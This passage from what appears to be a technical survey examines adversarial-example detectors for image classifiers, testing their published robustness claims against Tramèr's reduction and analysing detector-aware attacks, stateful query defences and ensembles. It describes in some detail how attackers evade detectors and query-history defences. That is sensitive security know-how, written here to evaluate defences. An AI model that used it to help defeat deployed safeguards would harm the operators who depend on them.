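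| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues | ImageNet | 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

Lee's detector uses Mahalanobis distance, a simple statistic computed from an ordinary network. If its figures held for every attack within 20/255, the detector would give a classifier 22 points better than the best one at 10/255. None of the detector papers claimed such a breakthrough in classification.

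Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art in all 12 cases, which is too strong for three of them. The implied classifier is ahead by 2 points for Yu's detector, 4 for Grosse's and 7 for an L2 result from Feinman and colleagues. Margins this small could come from using a slightly outdated classifier for comparison. The other nine are ahead by more than 10 points on at least one dataset, which is much harder to dismiss.

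The papers may also not have claimed what the table implies. Many tested against a fixed set of attacks, but Tramèr treated the results as estimates of the worst case. Grosse and colleagues, in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017), trained a classifier with one extra output for adversarial images. They said it either detected more than 80% of these images or forced the attacker to make changes more than 150% larger. This is a weaker claim than 98% robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.5. The survey is therefore better evidence that tests with fixed attacks overstate security than that twelve teams made false claims.

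Even tests against detector-aware attacks produced implausible results. On MNIST, Raghuram and colleagues' detector missed at most 5% of such attacks at an L2 distance of up to 8.9. According to Tramèr, that distance is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. An attacker could replace a picture of a 4 with a real picture of a 9, and no detector could reject it without also rejecting clean images. The attack in their test must have failed to find such replacements.

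### The comparison with newer classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since 2022, so some of the implied results may no longer look surprising. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which appears to be the highest published figure. The previous leader on RobustBench scored 71.07%. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust and ordinary models, and its robust CIFAR-10 models score between 27% and 64% at the same bound.

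Lee's detector still implies a classifier that would beat Wu and colleagues' result by at least 6 points. A classifier with 81% robust accuracy at 10/255 would have at least 81% at 8/255, because the larger bound allows every attack that the smaller one does.

The real gap is probably wider, since robust accuracy falls quickly as epsilon grows. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a small CIFAR-10 network with PGD training scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at 8/255, 33.30% at 12/255 and 22.29% at 16/255. The network lost about 3.4 points per 1/255 between the first two bounds, and the classifier in Tramèr's comparison lost about 3.3 between 4/255 and 10/255. At a similar rate, Wu and colleagues' classifier would score about 68% at 10/255, which is 13 points below what Lee's figures imply. The gap would be larger for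 Li's detector, which implies 80% at 13/255.

Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result is less clear-cut. It implies a robust accuracy of 96% at 2/255, which is slightly higher than the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' classifier on unattacked images (95.76%). The robust models in *VanillaBench* couldn't reach 96% either, because their clean accuracies are 82–94%. A classifier trained specifically for such a small bound might do better.

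The comparison has changed more on ImageNet. Tramèr's classifier had 55% robust accuracy at 1/255, while the best model in *VanillaBench* has 64% at 4/255. That model must be at least as accurate at 1/255 and may well exceed the 68% implied by Ma and Liu's ImageNet result, which therefore no longer looks like a breakthrough. Yu's 2-point lead has quite possibly disappeared too. Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector implies 76% at 5/255, still 12 points above the best model's accuracy at the easier bound of 4/255.

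The largest claims in the survey would therefore still be remarkable today, but a moderate claim is harder to dismiss than it was. For example, the 90% detector at 8/255 implies a 90% classifier at 4/255. Wu and colleagues' figures imply that their classifier's accuracy at 4/255 is between 75% and 96%, so a reader would now have to measure that accuracy before calling the claim implausible.

The check is also hard to apply to many newer detectors. Of the four from 2026, A4D has only AUC scores, SAEgis has no stated epsilon, and USAD works on batches. The fourth, by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, caught 92.9% of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.04, with a false positive rate of 5%. Its robust accuracy with detection would then be at least 87.9% minus the classifier's clean error, which implies a classifier with the same robust accuracy at an epsilon of 0.02, or about 5/255. With a clean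 error of 10%, that accuracy would be about 78%, which is no longer extraordinary.

### The value of a classifier that nobody can run

The obvious objection to Tramèr's argument is that the derived classifier is useless in practice. At an epsilon of 8/255, it has to search all the images within 4/255 of its input. Each value can take nine settings, so a CIFAR-10 picture has roughly 10 to the power 2,930 neighbours to check. A good detector could therefore exist even if nobody could build a usable classifier from it, and detection would then be easier for a defender in practice.

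Tramèr accepts that the search is infeasible but argues that computing power does not seem to be what limits robust classifiers. Schmidt proved, for a synthetic task, that more robust classifiers need more data however much computation is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the remaining errors are failures to generalise to new images. The derived classifier also uses its unlimited computation only after training, to search around each new image. If nobody knows how to use that kind of computation to make a classifier robust, claims about a detector that imply it can be done deserve suspicion.

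Newer results on data mostly support him. A smaller version of Wu and colleagues' model had 56.9% robust accuracy under forty-step PGD when they trained it on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the training images came from an image generator. But generating the extra images took computation, so data and computation are not really separate resources here. Longer training also raised the larger model's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, from 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data to 74.97% after 10,000.

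*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) is a more direct challenge. It proves that a defence that does extra computation after it sees the input, as Tramèr's classifier does, can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions and is presented in connection with generative tasks, where a model produces content instead of choosing a label. It weakens the general argument that data is the bottleneck, because it shows that computation at this stage can matter in principle, but it does not make 81% at 10/255 on CIFAR-10 any more likely.

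A defender could also replace the exhaustive search with gradient descent. This search may fail to find an accepted image, but if the detector is robust at ε on the original image, any accepted image it finds within ε/2 of the attacked one will have the right label. Anyone with a new detector could therefore test it by starting from images attacked within ε/2, searching within ε/2 of them for accepted images, and checking the labels. A wrong label would disprove the claim of robustness for that original image, because the accepted image would be within ε of it.

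*Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) used a gradient search for the converse construction. Its system, CPR, uses PGD to search near each input for an image with a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. A failed search is dangerous here because CPR then accepts an input that the exact version would have rejected. CPR therefore loses the theorem's guarantee, and the evidence for it comes from tests against attacks designed to defeat it. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a combined measure of wrong labels and penalised rejections by at least 7.3% compared with earlier methods.

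*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) applied the same construction to a setting in which the defender may adjust the model after receiving the test images without their labels. It reported 73.9% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier at the same bound. Tramèr's theorem suggests a stricter comparison with classifiers at 4/255, where robust accuracy was already about 79%. In the 2024 version, *Two Heads are Actually Better than One*, the result rose to 81.6%, slightly above the 79%. The theorem doesn't strictly apply, because it assumes a fixed detector. Still, the numbers are believable, and the system can be run, unlike the theoretical detector.

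### When rejection has a cost

The factor of two depends on a generous definition of success, which lets a detector reject slightly altered images without penalty. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign and then needs a person to step in.

They also found a detector that benefits from this gap in the definition. CCAT, by Stutz and colleagues (2020), rejected only 1.82% of clean MNIST images and had 75.5% robust accuracy with detection at an epsilon of 0.4. But for 99.3% of the test images, it rejected at least one altered version within 0.02 of the original.

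To measure this cost, Chen and colleagues count a rejection as an error if the image is within αε of the clean one, where α is between 0 and 1. They then consider a system that rejects anything within δε of the classifier's decision boundary. For two classes, they proved that its error rate is at most the classifier's robust risk at this bound:

ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε , (1 − δ)ε }

A larger δ protects against bigger attacks but causes more rejections close to clean images. The two terms are equal when δ = (1 − α)/2, which gives the smallest possible ε′, (1 + α)ε/2. For an epsilon of 8/255, this works out as follows:

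| Rejection counts as an error within | Best rejection margin | The classifier must be robust at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean images only) | 4/255 | 4/255 |
| 2/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
| 4/255 | 2/255 | 6/255 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 8/255 |

The top row is Tramèr's converse. If the system must also label every image within 4/255 correctly, the advantage of detection shrinks from a factor of two to 1.33, and in the last row it disappears. Chen and colleagues showed that the bound is tight, meaning that on some simple distributions no system can do better. A detector therefore helps less as an application's need for answers on slightly altered images grows.

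### Ensembles that can reject

The theorem also applies to ensembles. However a defender combines detection with an ensemble, the system either labels or rejects each image. Tramèr's construction uses only that output, so the whole ensemble counts as one detector, regardless of how many members it has or whether they fail on different images. Tramèr says the results extend to systems that make random choices. An ensemble that can't reject images is a classifier, and the right comparison is with other classifiers at the full epsilon.

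This gives a quick way to check claims about ensembles. Wei and Liu's XEnsemble labelled 88.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 7% of FGSM attacks at an epsilon of 0.0156 (about 4/255) got past it. If FGSM were the worst attack at that bound, XEnsemble's robust accuracy with detection would be at least 81.8%. The theorem would then imply a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 81.8% at 2/255. Tramèr's comparison classifier had 85% at 2/255, so the claim passes the check.

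Passing this check is weak evidence of security, however, because XEnsemble's models, without the cleaned copies, stopped no attacks by an attacker who knew all the models. The check can identify implausibly good figures, but a defence with modest figures may still fail completely against an attacker who takes the defence into account.

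## Whether detectors hold against attackers who know about them

Once an attack has changed the label, the system's security depends on the detector's bypass rate. That rate depends on what the attacker knows, and the measured rate also depends on how good the tester's attack was. Attackers fall into four groups, in rough order of how much they know:

| Attacker | What the attacker has | Evidence the defender needs |
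|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | The classifier only | Low bypass rates under strong static attacks at several strengths, and a reason to think attackers won't find out about the detector |
| Attacking a substitute | The detector's design, but not the trained detector | Tests with substitutes trained on other data, with many attempts per picture |
| Sending many queries | The system's answers to chosen images | Tests against attackers who know that the system looks for series of queries, and a false positive rate from real traffic |
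| Knowing the whole system | The classifier, the detector and its thresholds | A low bypass rate under attacks designed for this detector, preferably by people trying to break it |

An attacker who knows the whole system can use any attack available to one who knows less. So if a full-knowledge test gives a lower bypass rate than a static or substitute test at the same epsilon, the full-knowledge attack was too weak.

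### Unaware attackers and substitute models

Most published scores are based on the assumption that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. That assumption is hard to justify for a public service, because an attacker learns from a refusal that something is checking the images.

Feldsar, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Using Surrogate Models*, tested their detector against an attacker who builds a substitute for it. The detector trains simple models, such as logistic regression, to copy a neural network's predictions, and flags images on which the copies and the network differ. The attacker has full access to the network and knows the detector's type, training settings and target false positive rate, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data. The attacker therefore builds the substitute using a similar dataset, such as STL-10 in place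 of CIFAR-10. Feldsar and colleagues report that the detector worked about as well as it did against ordinary attacks.

This is useful evidence that detection holds against that attacker, but attacks made with a substitute model trained on data closer to the target's might transfer better. The gradient attacks also used an epsilon of 0.1 to 0.3, roughly three to ten times the usual 8/255, and larger changes may be easier to notice.

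If an image made on one substitute has a 5% chance of getting past the real detector, an attacker who tries 20 substitutes has a 64% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. A low average transfer rate is therefore poor protection unless the defender can limit the number of attempts.

### Detection from the history of queries

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can send the system an image, look at the answer, change the image slightly and try again. Square Attack, for example, may send 5,000 queries for one image. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed that the defender store past queries and check whether a new one belongs to a suspicious series, instead of judging each image alone.

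*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual parts of a stateful defence. A feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, and a store keeps the descriptions of earlier queries. If the new description is too similar to a stored one, the system rejects the query or bans the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner used a trained encoder to describe each query and measured its distance to its nearest neighbours in the store. According to *Blacklight* (2020), which proposes a faster system, the encoder was difficult to train for anything larger than CIFAR-10. The earlier system also cleared its history after each detection, so it caught only a small proportion of the queries in an attack, and a persistent attacker with several accounts could continue the attack.

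Blacklight replaces the encoder with fingerprints. To make them, it rounds pixel values coarsely and computes hashes, which are short codes that match when the rounded values match. If the rounding step were 50, 128 and 131 would both become 150, so a small change to an image would leave most of its hashes the same. Counting matching hashes takes much less computation than comparing whole images. In early tests, Blacklight reduced the success rate of leading query attacks to as low as 0%.

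These results did not hold once attackers took the query history into account. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng and Hooda, 2023) raised the attack success rate against recent systems of this kind from almost 0% to almost 100% on several datasets. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (January 2026) reported an attack on ImageNet that Blacklight never detected.

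*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes part of the weakness to comparing queries one pair at a time, since an attacker can keep each pair just below the similarity threshold. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these attacks, but it could also flag harmless queries that are very similar, such as a burst of photographs or frames from a video.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) is the most recent evaluation. Its two-stage system performed about as well as Blacklight against attacks that included Square Attack and a method other researchers had proposed for evading Blacklight. It identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, early enough to stop an attack that needs thousands. But the evaluation used only 20 query sequences for each attack, and even if a detector catches all 20, its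 true miss rate could be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. The average also gives little information about the slowest detections, which an attacker would want to reproduce.

Analysing query histories helps only when the attacker needs to experiment on the live system. An attacker who has copies of the classifier and the detector, or good substitutes, can develop the adversarial image offline and submit only the finished version.

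### Two conditions within one bound

To test a detector against an attacker with full knowledge, the tester looks for an image within epsilon of the original that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why this is harder than testing a classifier alone. With only a classifier, the tester can maximise its loss and clip the image to keep it within the bound. With a detector, the image must also meet a second complicated condition, being accepted by the detector, which clipping cannot enforce.

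Testers usually combine the two conditions into one score, with a weight for the detector. The combined score can be high even when one condition fails. Suppose the permitted images include these three, where a positive margin means that the attacker has met the condition:

| Image | Margin on the classifier | Margin on the detector | Sum | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +5 | −1 | 4 | No, the detector rejects it |
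| B | −1 | +5 | 4 | No, the label is still correct |
| C | +1 | +1 | 2 | Yes |

A tester who maximises the sum will choose A or B and report that the detector held, although C would have broken the system. No weight would make C the best choice in this example, because C beats A only if the detector's margin counts more than twice as much as the classifier's, and beats B only if the detector's margin counts less than half as much. Bryniarski and colleagues call the excess on one condition perturbation waste, because the attack has used up its permitted change on a condition it had already met. They add that the weight that suits a search may differ between its beginning and its end.

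Better attacks have repeatedly defeated detectors that initially had strong results. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten published detectors in 2017. In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues reduced the accuracy of four classifiers to 0%, while the detectors protecting them did no better than chance.

Readers can recognise some weak tests from their results. A larger epsilon allows every image that a smaller one allows, so an attack that succeeds less often as epsilon grows is not the strongest possible. A long search that gets past the detector less often than a single step is also suspicious. A careful paper would report how many images fooled the classifier, how many got past the detector, and how many did both.

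### Four attempts to train for this attacker

Defenders have responded by training the detector on attacks designed to evade it, or by training the classifier to recognise its own errors. *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (Pang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) trains the rejection rule together with the classifier. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) trains a separate detector, RADAR, on images made to fool it. *GraphRectify* presents a detector that a defender can move from one classifier to another, and *Learning to Verify* trains a second network to check the classifier's answers (both Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026).

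Their main CIFAR-10 results are below. The designers ran the attacks themselves in all four cases, so none of these figures comes from an independent test.

| System | Attacks used in training | Epsilon | False positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | On the classifier | 8/255 | At most 5% of correct answers rejected | 58.2% of accepted labels correct under static PGD |
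| Lapid and colleagues | Detector-aware | 16/255 | 5% | 1–2% of detector-aware attacks succeed |
| GraphRectify | On the classifier | 8/255 | Not reported | AUC 0.915 under detector-aware attacks |
| Learning to Verify | Detector-aware | 8/255 | 5.6% | 57% bypass rate under detector-aware PGD |

On these figures RADAR looks by far the strongest, but there are good reasons to doubt its result.

### Learning when the classifier is wrong

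Pang and colleagues start from an adversarially trained classifier, which labels more than half of attacked images correctly. Rejecting every attacked image would discard those correct answers, so they try to reject the images that the classifier mislabels, whether or not those images were attacked.

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its chosen label. Pang and colleagues define true confidence as the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. When the confidence is above 0.5, the true confidence is also above 0.5 if the chosen label is right, and below 0.5 if it is wrong, because two labels cannot both have more than half of the probability. For images with confidence above 0.5, knowing the true confidence would therefore be enough to separate right labels from wrong ones perfectly.

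The system doesn't know the correct label, so it learns an estimate, called rectified confidence:

R(x) = p_top(x) · A(x)

Here p_top is the ordinary confidence, and A, which lies between 0 and 1, is the output of a small extra network. Suppose the classifier gives cat 0.7, dog 0.2 and truck 0.1. If the picture shows a cat, A should be 1. If it shows a dog, A should be 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, so that R is 0.2. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a cross-entropy term that pulls R towards the true confidence, both computed on attacked images.

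They prove that the separation survives small errors in A. If A is within ξ/2 of its ideal value and the confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ), R is above 0.5 for a right label and below 0.5 for a wrong one. For example, if the error is at most 0.1, ξ is 0.2 and the confidence must exceed 0.556. For a right label, A is at least 0.9, so R is more than 0.9 × 0.556, or 0.5. For a wrong label with confidence c, the true confidence is at most 1 − c, so R is at most 1 − c + 0.1c, which is less than 0.5.

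The proof does not establish how often A will be that accurate on images chosen by an attacker, who can search for ones where it is less accurate. Pang and colleagues estimate that learning A to within 0.05 is about as hard as a classification task with 20 classes. Keeping A accurate on every image within the bound would resemble training a certified classifier. This fits Tramèr's conclusion that robust rejection doesn't avoid the difficulty of robust classification.

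Under ten-step PGD at 8/255, rejecting images by ordinary confidence gave 57.2% accuracy on accepted images, and rejecting them by rectified confidence gave 58.4%. Rejecting them by the true confidence would have given 88.8%, so the extra network achieved very little of the possible improvement. Pang and colleagues do not report a bypass rate, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If the classifier labels 53.6% of attacked images correctly before any rejection, as their comparison model does, and the system rejects 5% of those correct answers, about 78% of the wrong labels get through.

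They also tried attacks not used in training. At 16/255, accuracy on accepted images was 35.3% with their method and 34.8% with ordinary confidence. When they added their method to CCAT, accuracy at 8/255 was 53.9% under PGD but only 36.5% under an attack that tries several target labels. Accuracy was much higher under AutoAttack, at 84.3%, but this test was easier. AutoAttack returns the clean original whenever it fails to change a label, so the detector only had to separate clean images from attacked images not designed to evade it.

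In detector-aware tests with five attack objectives, the method outperformed the ordinary-confidence baseline. Pang and colleagues also measured the smallest L-infinity change that would fool both the classifier and the detector. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 38.6, presumably on the 0–255 scale, compared with 15.0 for fooling the classifier alone. However, an attack counted as successful only if its rejection score was better than the median for training images. A deployed system that accepts 95% of correct answers would use a much looser threshold, so 38.6 overstates the protection.

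### Training the detector on attacks against itself

RADAR leaves the classifier unchanged. Its detector is a separate network that outputs a probability g that the image is adversarial. Lapid and colleagues first trained it on ordinary PGD images, then continued with images made to fool both the classifier and the detector. For each clean image x and its attacked version x′, training minimises:

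loss = −½ · [ ln(1 − g(x)) + ln g(x′) ]

The loss is low when the detector assigns a low probability of attack to clean images and a high one to attacked images. As the detector improves, training keeps producing new attacks against its current version.

Before this second stage, the detectors had an AUC of 1.00 against PGD on all three datasets, but only about 0.13 on CIFAR-10 against detector-aware attacks. At a 5% false positive rate, about 85% of these attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 and 98–99% on the other two datasets. After the second stage, the attacks' average success rate on CIFAR-10 was 1–2%, and the worst of the six detectors let through 6%. Most of the detectors also had an AUC of at least 0.99 when paired with classifiers not used in their training.

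RADAR was trained on one of Bryniarski and colleagues' two detector-aware attacks and tested on both, plus ordinary PGD. The only new detector-aware attack in the tests was therefore closely related to the one used in training.

The test results are also inconsistent with a full-strength attack. Lapid and colleagues found that attacks generally succeeded less often as epsilon grew, which they interpreted as better detection of larger changes. But any image that succeeds at a smaller bound is also allowed at 16/255, so a full-strength attack there would succeed at least as often against the same detector. At smaller bounds, up to 17% of attacks succeeded on some detectors, and the attack at 16/255 missed some of those successful images.

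Tramèr's check supports the same conclusion. RADAR's ResNet-50 version had a clean error of 6.6%, a false positive rate of 5% and no successful attacks at 16/255. These figures would give it a robust accuracy with detection of at least 88%, which would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255. Wu and colleagues' classifier, one of the most robust published, reaches 75%.

Lapid and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 99.8% at 8/255 and a 5% false positive rate. This can't be robust accuracy with detection, because their classifiers mislabelled at least 5% of clean images on every dataset. After the new training, the attacker's loss soon stopped improving, which they took as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking could produce the same pattern. Their results show that a detector can learn to resist the attacks it trains on, but an attack success rate of 1–2% is not a credible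 estimate of the worst case.

### A detector that moves between classifiers

GraphRectify mainly addresses the fact that a detector that reads a classifier's activations usually stops working when the defender replaces the classifier. The detector takes activations from four stages of the network, treats each stage as a node in a graph, and links stages whose activations point in similar directions. For a new classifier, GraphRectify keeps the graph part of the detector and trains small modules that adjust the new classifier's activations to fit it.

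The training loss has three terms:

loss = detection + 0.1 · separation + 0.0001 · energy

The detection term is cross-entropy for telling clean images from attacked ones. The separation term keeps a clean image close to a cropped or flipped copy of itself and pushes its attacked version at least a fixed distance away. The energy term encourages linked stages to disagree more on attacked images than on clean ones. All the attacked images in training were made with PGD against the classifier alone, so the detector had not trained on any of the detector-aware attacks in the tests.

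Across three datasets at 8/255, the adjusted detector had an average AUC of 0.877 under those attacks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier and 0.299 for the old detector moved without adjustment. The advantage depended on having enough data for the new classifier. With 1% of the training data, the detector trained from scratch did better, with an AUC of 0.789 compared with 0.764.

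These results are good evidence that part of a detector can be reused, but weaker evidence of security. The paper reports a detection accuracy of 70.8% at a fixed threshold, but no bypass rate or false positive rate. If half of the images were clean, the false positive rate and the share of missed attacks would add up to 58%, which would be poor for most uses.

It is also odd that the single-step attack, FGSM, reduced the AUC to 0.836, while a 100-step attack reduced it only to 0.912. The comparison isn't exact, because FGSM may have fooled the classifier less often. But all the attacks gave the classifier and the detector equal weight, and the classifier's loss can keep rising long after the label is wrong. The longer attacks may therefore have wasted their permitted change on the classifier. A tester could check this by varying the weight and counting only images that fool both the classifier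 and the detector.

### A second network that checks the answer

*Learning to Verify* has the more informative test. Its verifier starts as a copy of the classifier, then trains on clean images and on hard examples within 8/255 while the classifier stays fixed. Each hard example is meant to make the classifier choose a particular wrong label, stop the verifier from choosing the correct one, and produce activations typical of the wrong class. The last requirement uses activation signatures, which record how real members of a class differ from attacked images that the classifier assigns to it.

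For a clean image x with label y and a hard example x′, the verifier v minimises:

loss = ℓ(v(x), y) + 1.5 · ℓ(v(x′), y) + 0.5 · KL(f(x) ‖ v(x))

The function ℓ is a smoothed form of cross-entropy. The last term penalizes the difference between the verifier's probabilities on clean images and those of the classifier f. The verifier learns to give the right label to attacked images, as in adversarial training.

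The system scores each image as one minus the probability that the verifier gives to the classifier's label. If the classifier predicts "dog" and the verifier gives dog a probability of 0.3, the score is 0.7. The system rejects the image if its score is above the threshold for the predicted label, which is the 95th percentile of the scores of clean images with that predicted label.

The bypass rates under detector-aware attacks were:

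| Attack | Bound | Seen in training? | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | Yes | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |
| APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size | L-infinity, 8/255 | No | 57.5% | 56.8% | 51.2% |
| AutoAttack, then detector-aware PGD | L-infinity, 8/255 | No | 57.1% | 56.0% | 51.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner style | L2, 3.0 | No | 95.6% | 94.5% | 37.6% |

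The false positive rate was between 5.1% and 5.6%. The three L-infinity attacks gave similar results, which is encouraging, although all three rely on similar gradient searches. The L2 attack may go well beyond the L-infinity bound, so its success doesn't contradict the L-infinity results, but it shows that little of the protection carries over to L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

Older detectors did far worse when Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked each one directly, with bypass rates of 97–100%. A simplified Mahalanobis detector had an AUC of 0.006 on CIFAR-10, meaning it almost always rated the attacked images as more normal than the clean ones. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's earlier work on response profiles, Mahalanobis distance had kept an average AUC of 0.693 under detector-aware attacks. The classifiers and exact measures differ, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how strong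 the earlier attacks were.

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on detector-aware attacks. In a single comparison run on CIFAR-10, the bypass rate rose from 53.8% to 99.8% without this training. The signatures made detection slightly worse. When Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed them, the average bypass rate under PGD fell from 57.2% to 51.1%, though the verifier became somewhat less accurate on clean images.

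A bypass rate of 57% is still high. On CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly labels 93.0% of clean images, and at least 96.4% of the attacks hit their target label. Robust accuracy with detection is therefore between about 34% and 42% against this attack, after accounting for the bypass and false positive rates. An attacker who tried all nine wrong labels for each image would probably push it lower. Pang and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18, which has the same design, had 48.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the same bound without rejecting any images.

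The verifier system accepts and correctly labels at least 87% of clean images, while a comparable ResNet-18 with adversarial training correctly labels 82.7%. A defender who expects few attacks might reasonably prefer the verifier system, but the ResNet-18 would be better for one who expects every image to be an attack.

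## Whether the members of an ensemble fail on the same images

A second component adds little if it fails on the same images as the first. In *Learning to Verify*, the verifier started as a copy of the classifier, and about 57% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images that fooled the classifier also got past the verifier.

### The first systematic test

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences can make a strong one, and believed they were the first to study this systematically. They attacked three combined defences with full knowledge of each. Two of these, feature squeezing and specialists+1, had parts that their designers chose to complement each other. Feature squeezing compares the predictions for an image and its simplified copies, while Abbasi and Gagné's specialists+1 is an ensemble of specialists and a generalist. He, Wei and colleagues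 built the third defence from detectors by Gong, Metzen, Feinman and their respective colleagues, and it rejected an image if any of the three detectors did.

For each test, they drew 100 random test images, dropped those the classifier already mislabelled, and searched for small changes that would defeat the whole defence. They measured these changes by L2 distance, so their figures don't transfer directly to an L-infinity bound. For example, a CIFAR-10 image changed by an L2 distance of 0.18 could be well within an L-infinity bound of 8/255 or far outside it.

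The attacks defeated all three defences. The table gives the average L2 distance of the successful images:

| Combined defence | Images | No defence | Stronger part alone | Combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1 | MNIST | 1.38 | – | 2.50 |
| Three joined detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | – | 0.18 |

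On MNIST, fooling combined feature squeezing took 23.3% more distortion than fooling its stronger part, colour reduction. On CIFAR-10 it took less, which is odd because the combined detector includes colour reduction. An image that this detector accepts gets similar predictions before and after colour reduction, so it should usually fool a classifier that relies on colour reduction alone. The separate attack on colour reduction probably missed some smaller changes that would have worked. These distances are only the smallest the attacks found, so small differences between them mean little.

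Specialists+1 looks better because fooling it took 81.2% more distortion than fooling a single classifier, but the ensemble may not account for the whole increase. The attacker had to make the ensemble output a randomly chosen wrong label, while the figure for the single classifier appears to come from a test in which any wrong label counted. Reaching a particular label usually takes a larger change. For the 33 images whose target was a label that attacks commonly produce for that class, the average distance was only 1.86, although Abbasi and Gagné had designed the specialists around those confusions.

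Combining the three detectors raised the distance by about 60%, from 0.11 to 0.18. This made the attack harder, but He and colleagues judged the changes to the images still too small to see.

### How often images transfer between detectors

To find out why joining the detectors helped so little, He and colleagues made images against one detector at a time and tried them on the other two:

| Detector that the images had to fool | Made against Gong's | Made against Metzen's | Made against Feinman's |
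|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's | 100% | 51% | 21% |
| Metzen's | 43% | 100% | 18% |
| Feinman's | 96% | 92% | 100% |

Images made against one detector fooled another 18% to 96% of the time. Images made against Gong's detector nearly always fooled Feinman's, but those made against Feinman's fooled Gong's only 21% of the time. A defender who already has Gong's detector would gain very little from adding Feinman's, which catches 4% of the images that beat Gong's, and more from adding Metzen's, which catches 57%.

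The table also limits how many of the images made against one detector could have fooled all three. Of the images made against Gong's detector, between 39% and 43% fooled all three, because 96% fooled Feinman's and 43% fooled Metzen's. The share is between 43% and 51% for images made against Metzen's detector, and at most 18% for those made against Feinman's. An attacker who targeted only one detector would therefore have failed to fool all three about half the time or more.

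Transfer explains only part of the ensemble's weakness, although He et al. suggest it as the explanation. Few of the images made against Feinman's detector transferred, yet a search aimed at all three detectors found images that fooled them all at a distance of 0.18.

### Why members share weaknesses

The members of an ensemble usually learn from the same images and labels, and often have the same architecture. If a faint pattern in the pixels helps one network recognise trucks, it will probably help the others too, and an attacker who alters it weakens all of them.

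The linear classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation gives a rough idea of how much overlap an attacker needs. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of equal size, and the signs of the weights agree for 75% of the pixel values. The attacker can change those values in ways that hurt both classifiers. For the other 25%, any change that hurts one classifier helps the other, so the attacker targets each classifier on half of these values and the effects cancel. Each classifier's total then moves by 75% of the maximum the bound allows. An image aimed at only one classifier would move the other's total by 50% of the maximum.

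If the two sets of weights are unrelated, the signs agree for about half of the values. An image aimed at one classifier then has no effect on the other on average, so transfer is close to zero. A joint attack still moves both by 50% of the maximum. With eight unrelated classifiers, a joint attack moves each by 27% on average, and with 32 it moves each by 14%. Halving the attacker's effect therefore takes about four times as many members, even when they are unrelated, and real members fall short of this ideal because they share data and features.

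Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measured shared weaknesses by counting attacks. For a pool of M models and one original image, their measure is:

systemic robustness = (fewest altered images that together fool a chosen share of the models) / M

With 20 models and a share of 85%, the attacks must together fool 17 models. If one altered image fools all 17, the measure is 1/20, or 0.05. If the attacker needs four images, it is 0.20.

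One study compared three pools of MNIST classifiers under PGD attacks with an L-infinity bound. In the least diverse pool, the networks differed only in their random starting weights. The middle pool also varied the training data and settings, and the most diverse pool varied the architecture as well. At an epsilon of 0.05, fooling the most diverse pool took substantially more distinct attacks than fooling either of the others, and it kept an advantage at larger bounds. Part of this advantage may come from stronger individual networks, because the study's measure takes its highest value, 1, when the attacks can't fool enough of the models.

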